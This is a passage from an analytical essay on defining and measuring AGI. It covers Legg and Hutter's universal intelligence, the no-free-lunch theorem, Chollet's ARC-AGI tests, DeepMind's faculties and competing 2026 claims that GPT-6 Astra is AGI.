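The AI data support a general factor as a description of how models differ, but give almost no support to the CHC broad abilities. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same pattern in 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and there was no sign of a second. The general factor has appeared in several collections of scores, although these share many models and benchmarks. Its cause is unknown, and it may be weaker among models of similar age and size.

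The failure to find the broad abilities is less conclusive, because nobody has tested most of them properly. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or speed, so they couldn't have found those factors.

A wider battery of tests might reveal a separate factor for visual puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In six of the models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles. But the study tested only ten models, so the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

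A strong general factor also doesn't mean that the models' abilities are evenly developed. Every model could be excellent at algebra and terrible at remembering yesterday's conversation, and the general factor could still be strong if the models that did better on one also did better on the other.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that factor analysis can also miss an ability if no benchmark tests it or if the models hardly differ in it. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analysis would find no memory factor.

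## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition is meant to apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, but Legg and Hutter arrived at it by looking for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. It doesn't list any abilities. Reasoning, planning and memory count only because they help an agent achieve its goals, and another agent might do as well with capacities that humans don't have.

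### One score for every kind of agent

Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so psychologists reward the behaviour they want. Legg and Hutter use the same approach for all agents. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. Chess, a maze and an exam can all be environments. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = sum over every μ in *E* of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

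| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| *E* | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| *K*(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
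| 2^(−*K*(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but 58 also fits a rule, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48. A tester would mark 58 wrong only because that rule is needlessly complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

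A toy case with two environments, Up and Switch, shows how the formula works. In both, the agent can press a button marked "up" or one marked "down". Up rewards pressing "up", and Switch rewards pressing a different button from last time. The first press never earns anything, the second can earn 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on.

Three agents play. The stubborn agent always presses up. The alternator presses up, down, up, down, whatever happens. The learner presses up twice, keeps pressing up if the second press earned a reward, and otherwise starts to alternate.

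| Agent | Reward in Up | Reward in Switch | Score if Up takes 3 bits and Switch 5 | Score if Up takes 5 bits and Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Alternator | 1/3 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.135 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

If Up takes 3 bits to describe and Switch takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The learner then scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2, or 0.141, and comes first. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for "not the same as last time", Switch might take 3 bits and Up 5. The alternator, which never learns, would then beat the learner.

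Because the measure covers infinitely many environments, an agent usually can't score well by mastering one task. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They admit, however, that changing the reference machine, their term for the language in which environments are described, can change which of two agents is more intelligent. The change in an environment's weight is limited, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length. But each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so even a 10-bit translator could change it by a factor of 1,024.

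### Heaven, hell and the choice of language

Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much difference a badly chosen machine could make. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine.

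Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which the first action decides everything. One button leads to "heaven", with full reward forever, and any other leads to "hell", with no reward ever. They make heaven a button that AIXI would not press first, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that presses the heaven button first scores at least 0.999. Every agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

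The example is rigged, as they acknowledge, and nobody would choose such a machine by accident. But ruling it out requires a reason to prefer some machines to others, and an earlier attempt to identify the most natural ones mathematically failed. Requiring a short translator to some ordinary language doesn't help, because someone has to choose that language. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore avoids a human standard but relies on a different one that someone has to choose.

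The measure also can't serve directly as a test, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter use the example of randomness to defend a definition that nobody can fully apply. A sequence of digits could pass every existing test for randomness and still follow a hidden pattern. They argue that this would be a reason to improve the tests, not to redefine "random".

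### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test for any person, animal or machine, at any level of intelligence or speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any point and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. It also excludes environments where an agent could get permanently stuck with high or low rewards, whatever it does next.

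Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. Players moved between coloured squares on a screen, with three squares in the easiest exercise and nine in the last. Two symbols moved in repeating patterns, one leaving rewards in the squares it visited and the other leaving penalties. The players had to work out which was which and where to go next. Each person did seven exercises, making 350 moves in all.

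Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, took the same test. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The comparison favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. They also reset it before every exercise, whereas people could be misled by what they had learned in the previous one. Still, people and the program both did worse when the symbols followed more complex patterns, so the measure of complexity reflected difficulty to some extent.

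Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough. This conclusion is sensible, but the scores alone don't support it, because they could equally mean that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted the test because people can do so many things that Q-learning can't. They had derived the test without reference to humans but still expected it to give humans a believable score.

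### Measuring difficulty without a population

An IQ score shows how someone compares with other people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a machine can't have an IQ in this sense, because AI systems don't form a species or any other uniform group to compare it with. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that every intelligence test in practical use lacks a mathematical basis or can't be given to every kind of system, and that most have both faults.

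Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to measure abilities by the properties of tasks. His C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, asks people to continue sequences of letters like these:

| Sequence | Next letter | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | 14 |

The second sequence is harder than the first because it combines two series, a, c, e, g and a, z, y, x. A sequence's complexity depends on the length of the program that produces it and on how long that program takes to run. Including the running time makes the complexity possible to calculate. If someone can solve sequences only up to a complexity of 12, that result is meaningful even if nobody else has taken the test. In the imaginary town of identical people, where factor analysis found no g, the C-Test would still show how complex a sequence everyone could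 solve.

The same approach can measure how general a system is. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 20. If each level has the same number of tasks, both solve the same number, but the first is more general because it has no gaps below its limit.

Tasks can also define separate abilities. In a sequence test, nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next, so the test measures prediction. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that if actions do affect what comes next, the test-taker also has to plan. Prediction and planning are different abilities because the tasks require different things, even if people who are good at one are also good at the other. Defining abilities by task avoids a basic weakness of the CHC model, which can't be used to find an ability that everyone has to the same degree.

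The results still depend on which tasks the tester includes. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that a simple program like Sanghi's can also do well on the C-Test.

### No free lunch

Testers can't avoid choosing among tasks by including every possible one and counting them all equally. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. For each pair of opening digits, one string ends in 0 and one ends in 1, so whatever the program predicts, it will be right for exactly four of the eight. A program that expects the last digit to repeat does no better than one that expects it to change.

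The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to problem-solving in general. If every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average. One method can do better than another only over problems in which some patterns are more common than others. If the digits stand for wet and dry days, and wet days tend to follow wet days, the program that predicts repetition will do better.

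Some critics argue that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it applies only when all problems count equally, and their formula gives simple environments more weight. They are right, but this means the formula can rank agents only because they chose which environments count most. An agent is generally intelligent over some range of problems, so a definition that doesn't mention humans needs another way to specify that range.

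In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet deliberately limits his measure of intelligence to human tasks. He argues that a useful measure must specify which tasks it covers, and that human tasks are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess for now. He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself quite specialised. People are very good at finding their way in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost helpless in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Factor analysis of people's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would probably find a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive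 on the surface of Venus.

The no-free-lunch theorem supports Chollet's claim that a measure needs a scope, but it doesn't show that the scope has to be human. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' test with coloured squares also had a scope, and both people and a program could attempt it. The advantage of human tasks is practical, because researchers already have a good idea of who is good at them and so are more likely to notice when a test goes wrong.

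### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet uses a human standard for intelligence, but he warns against using any list of human abilities, including the CHC model, as a strict template for AI, because psychologists still disagree about the list and it may be too centred on humans. He would also leave out reading and writing, which count for 10% of the score in the 2025 definition of AGI, because a system that learns efficiently should be able to acquire them.

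Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, a system's score on one task is

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Value is how much the task matters to whoever is measuring, and skill is how well the system learns to do it. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the solution goes further beyond both what the system started with and the simplest program that handles the practice examples. Priors are the part of the solution the system started with, and experience is the useful new information it got from practice. The system's intelligence is its average score over all tasks in the scope.

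Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The other needs experience of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. The faster learner scores twice as high. Chollet's definition does better than an IQ score here, because it would give Sanghi's program almost nothing on number sequences. She had given the program the rules, so it had nothing left to learn.

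Chollet's definition still has the technical problems of universal intelligence. Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and they vary with the programming language. Chollet also calls the choice of values subjective and says the definition is meant to be useful, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but doubts that learning efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence.

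### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to put these ideas into practice. They are meant to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, for example, that objects don't suddenly vanish and that small numbers can be added. Chollet thinks humans share most of this knowledge with other primates. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

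In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The standard setup handicaps the model much as a person would be handicapped by forgetting everything except their own notes. The higher score seems a better guide to what the system can do in normal use, although ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup too.

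ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected a clear difference in efficiency between people and AI to remain, even on games that the AI could finish.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did. But the number of actions measures only experience with the game, while Chollet's formula also includes relevant knowledge the player already had. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes shouldn't take it. Nobody knows how much of what GPT-6 Astra learned in training was useful in these games, so its efficiency by Chollet's formula is unknown.

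ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and real life often doesn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar concern that the whole approach may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives this concern some support.

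### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list, would not qualify, because it has all the knowledge it needs from the start. Legg and Hutter would count such a machine as intelligent if it did well in enough environments, regardless of how it worked.

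They quote Wang's definition and object to the part about resources. They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limits. And if someone found a way to build computers without such limits, it would be odd to deny that those machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person wouldn't be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The rat is a good objection to ranking agents by how few resources they use, but Wang's definition requires only that an intelligent agent can cope when it doesn't have enough.

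*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares many definitions and also settles on adaptation, describing AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist doesn't need to see, hear or be human, so this definition wouldn't exclude a text-only mind. If "scientist" means a professional scientist, though, most well-educated adults wouldn't meet the definition.

AI systems can already do some of a scientist's work. The AGI Society discusses OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model produced the proposed proof and that it then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and check it. An artificial scientist would presumably also have to choose its own questions and design experiments.

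Defining intelligence as adaptation comes closest to avoiding any reference to humans, but it doesn't let us compare agents that have adapted to different environments. Legg and Hutter point out that if the measure were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say which other problems an intelligent agent should be able to solve.

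## Should a definition of AGI refer to human abilities at all?

Every definition in the last section that left out human abilities still needed someone to choose which problems count. Humans are an obvious guide to that choice, and most definitions of AGI refer to them. But these definitions use humans in very different ways, and the objection to the CHC list applies to some more than others.

### Definitions, procedures and evidence

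A drunk driver can be defined as someone whose drinking has made them worse at driving. Police officers operationalise this definition with a breath test and a legal limit, while slurred speech is evidence that a driver meets it. The breath test can be a good procedure even if a few people under the limit drive badly and a few over it drive well. But the test would be a poor way to tell whether an elephant was drunk, because legislators chose the limit with people in mind.

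The CHC list could play any of these roles. If it is a definition of general intelligence, a single counterexample refutes it, and Helen Keller is one because she could have scored at most 72%. If it is an operationalisation, rare exceptions matter less, but it has to work for the systems people will use it on. AI systems are a hard case because they can have some abilities while lacking others that usually accompany them in people.

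If the list only provides evidence, the objection is much weaker. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI systems are generally intelligent, and that 18 of those 20 score above 90%, as do 4 of the other 80. A score above 90% is then neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. But 18 of the 22 high scorers are generally intelligent, so a high score raises the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 20% to 82%, and a lower score reduces it to under 3%. The real numbers are unknown, because nobody has a collection of AI systems sorted into those that are generally intelligent and those that aren't.

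Hendrycks and colleagues aren't consistent about whether the ten abilities are part of their definition. They present the abilities as a way to operationalise a one-sentence definition, but they also write that their definition "specifies a large collection of well-scoped tasks", which makes the tasks part of it. The Hacker News commenter doubted that the abilities could *define* intelligence. That objection rules out the list as a definition, but it doesn't apply to the one-sentence version, which doesn't mention the abilities.

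### Copying the parts of a human mind

Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical argument for copying the human list. They compare a mind to an engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower and the abilities as its parts. A weak part limits the whole engine, so engineers need to test each part to find out what to fix. For example, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage revealed a real weakness that its excellent mathematics results would otherwise have hidden.

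An AI system might be intelligent without having every ability that human intelligence depends on, just as an electric car can have plenty of horsepower without a fuel pump. A list of human abilities can help find deficits in minds that work like human ones, but it is an open question how far AI systems work that way.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists human abilities, but it draws on different evidence: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier helped write the definition of universal intelligence, which doesn't mention humans.

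| Faculty | What it covers | Closest part of the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, voice, image generation |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | No heading of its own |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | General knowledge and the memory headings |
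| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | No heading of its own |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back responses, switching flexibly | Some of the reasoning tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to others | Theory of mind, under reasoning |

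In the evaluation, researchers first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private and have outsiders check the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no total.

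According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If people's scores on the faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in 11 is above the median on every one. This follows if each score is one random draw minus a second draw shared by all ten scores, because all ten are then above the median only when the shared draw is the lowest of the 11. So a system could be as capable as a typical adult and still fall below the median on at least one faculty, as about ten adults in 11 do.

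DeepMind's researchers don't rely on factor analysis, so they can include abilities that everyone has to the same degree. But their list is still based only on humans, which the commenter also objected to. Ranking a machine among people also assumes that a task measures the same thing in both, which isn't true of repeating digits.

Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI systems, and note that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They present the ten faculties as a hypothesis about what a highly general and capable system needs, and say that researchers still have to test how each one relates to real-world performance. Their hypothesis is easier to defend than a definition would be, because a counterexample would only require them to revise it.

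Whether their framework would exclude a text-only mind depends on how tests of sight, hearing and text are combined into one score for perception, which they leave open. They count taking in text directly as a kind of perception, although people can read only by sight or touch, and they say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. If a researcher averaged the three scores, a text-only mind could fall below the human median, which would count as a significant cognitive weakness under the framework, and the objection to the 2025 list would apply here too. If the researcher took the best score instead, the same mind could pass and the objection would not apply.

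The paper profiles three imaginary systems and no real ones. Half of the faculties lacked good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Grading performance on tasks

An earlier DeepMind proposal, the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades systems by what they can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a "competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was a narrow virtuoso, while the language models of 2024 were only "emerging" AGI,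 roughly level with an unskilled person.

This scheme largely avoids the objection about necessary abilities, because a system without sight fails only the tasks that need sight, and the general grades require most tasks, not all. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that Morris and colleagues don't require consciousness, and that they think physical skills make a system more general but aren't essential.

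But whether a system can do "most tasks" depends on how the tester counts them. A system that can do 60 text tasks and none of 40 visual ones can do most of the list. If the tester splits each visual task in two, the same system can do only 60 out of 140, or 43%, and it fails. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the scheme because it treats systems as simply narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead.

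The comparison with skilled adults also sets a standard that no individual person can meet. A competent AGI would have to draft contracts as well as a typical lawyer, write software as well as a typical programmer, and match a typical skilled adult in most other skills.

### Asking no more of machines than of people

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, object to standards for general intelligence that individual people can't meet. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, they argued that language models already had general intelligence. They start from clear cases rather than an exact threshold. People have general intelligence, for example, and pocket calculators don't.

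Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

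Chen and colleagues also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, skill at everything or a human kind of mind. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent for lacking that ability. They don't think a body is necessary either. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent.

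Daniel Story, a reader of the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, but say that requiring it to have a body shows a bias towards humans. If humans are the standard, it isn't biased to require something that humans have. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost all" allows for some missing tasks, but they would then have to say which tasks matter. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related criticism that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

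The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to their use of evidence. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they know someone has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, it can be reasonable to want more evidence from a machine than from a person, even if both have to meet the same standard. For example, many language models can repeat long lists of digits but often fail to reverse short ones.

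Chen and colleagues are right that AGI shouldn't have to be better than any human. But it doesn't follow that a conversation and some exam results, which would be plenty of evidence for a new colleague, are enough for a machine. (Maudlin goes further and thinks that answers alone could never be enough, because a huge look-up table like Block's could produce them.)

### Economic output

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition addresses what workers and governments most want to know. It also applies regardless of how a system does the work, so a text-only mind could qualify if enough valuable work needed only text.

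OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. That is a good argument against a profit target, but not against the definition in OpenAI's charter, since an iPhone doesn't outperform humans at most work.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, discuss a better objection to the charter, that its focus on economically valuable work treats other work as less valuable. Looking after a child is economically valuable in the usual sense when a nanny is paid to do it, but not when a parent does it unpaid, though both need the same abilities. If wages or laws changed, an AI system could start or stop being AGI under the charter without any change in what it could do.

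Economic evidence can also be hard to interpret. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed the economist Basil Halperin, who expects real interest rates to rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth. So rates should jump if investors think AGI is about to transform the economy. But a study Halperin cites found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases, which suggests that the releases didn't raise investors' expectations of growth. The fall in yields is weak evidence about general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system that cost too much to run might not affect growth.

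### Giving up the word

Some researchers would rather stop arguing about AGI, as in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would keep discussing machine intelligence, but more openly. They explain that agreement is hard because "intelligent", like "healthy", both describes something and praises it. People who want different things from AI will therefore define intelligence differently, and more test results won't settle the disagreement.

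More specific terms are often more useful than "AGI", which is a good reason to drop the word. Hendrycks and colleagues define six other kinds of AI by what they can do, including "pandemic AI", which could design and produce a dangerous new pathogen, and "recursive AI", which could do all AI research without human help. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know whether a system is a pandemic AI, and the system's AGI Score wouldn't show that.

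But companies will probably go on using the term "AGI" even if researchers don't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever sets the definition determines when a company can say AGI has arrived, which may affect the company's market value and how governments regulate it. If independent researchers refuse to define AGI, the companies that profit from it will have more influence over what the term means.

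### "Human-level" and "general"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "human-level" and "general" as one idea. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates them in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate, so he thinks AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, disagrees. He expects a truly intelligent system to reason better than people after reading far less than they do, a standard that people themselves can't meet.

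"Human-level" needs a human standard, but the quantity being measured doesn't have to be specific to humans. The engineer James Watt compared his steam engines with horses to sell them, and the comparison gave us horsepower. Power is the rate of doing work, so engines would have it even if horses had never existed. If general intelligence were a quantity like power, a definition of AGI could use humans only to set the unit. But there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence without choosing a set of problems.

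Humans could also be the starting point for a definition without being the definition itself. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can use examples to fix what a word refers to before they know what the examples have in common. People learned the word "water" from rivers and rain, but it refers to anything with the same chemical make-up, so there can be water on a comet. Similarly, "general intelligence" might refer to whatever lets humans handle so many kinds of problem. Another mind could have it without being able to see or read.

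This is a good answer to the complaint that a definition for all minds shouldn't depend on data from one kind of mind. But it works for water because every sample turned out to be H₂O, whereas jade turned out to be two different minerals. General intelligence may have no single underlying nature either, since psychologists can't tell whether g comes from one ability, many overlapping ones or abilities that help each other grow. If there is no single nature, pointing at humans won't determine which other minds have general intelligence.

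Flight is a better comparison for general intelligence than water. People learned the word "flight" from birds and insects, and they apply it to jets because jets do the same thing, even though they work differently. If general intelligence is also something a mind does, a definition of AGI can refer to humans to specify which problems matter and how well a system should do on them. It doesn't need to list the abilities humans use to solve them.

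### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

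Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote three days after the release that AGI had arrived. Roytburg notes that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company but didn't mention that test in September. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

The AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The table shows how much the choice of definition, test or threshold matters. The 21% figure is Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index.

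| Standard | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% on the ten abilities | No official score |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No pass mark, only a comparison with people | Apparently no published profile |
| Morris and colleagues' "competent" grade | Matching the median skilled adult on most tasks | Doubtful, since it matched professionals on only about 21% of projects |
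| Chen and colleagues | The kind of behaviour that shows intelligence in people | Yes, if earlier models already qualified |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Huang's definition in March | Creating a $1 billion company | No known example |

People can therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, so for him one such failure is enough to show that Astra isn't AGI. Chen and colleagues could accept the same failure and still call Astra generally intelligent. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant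 marketing term".

The AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. For the imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against giving Astra credit for OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model. That warning is sensible because ten narrow systems could each pass a different test without any of them being general.

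One test in the comparison is a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They specified in advance that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do, so this test may also require more of machines than of people. But because Marcus and Brundage named the tasks and the pass mark, anyone can check whether a system has passed, which isn't possible with Brockman's or Huang's claim.
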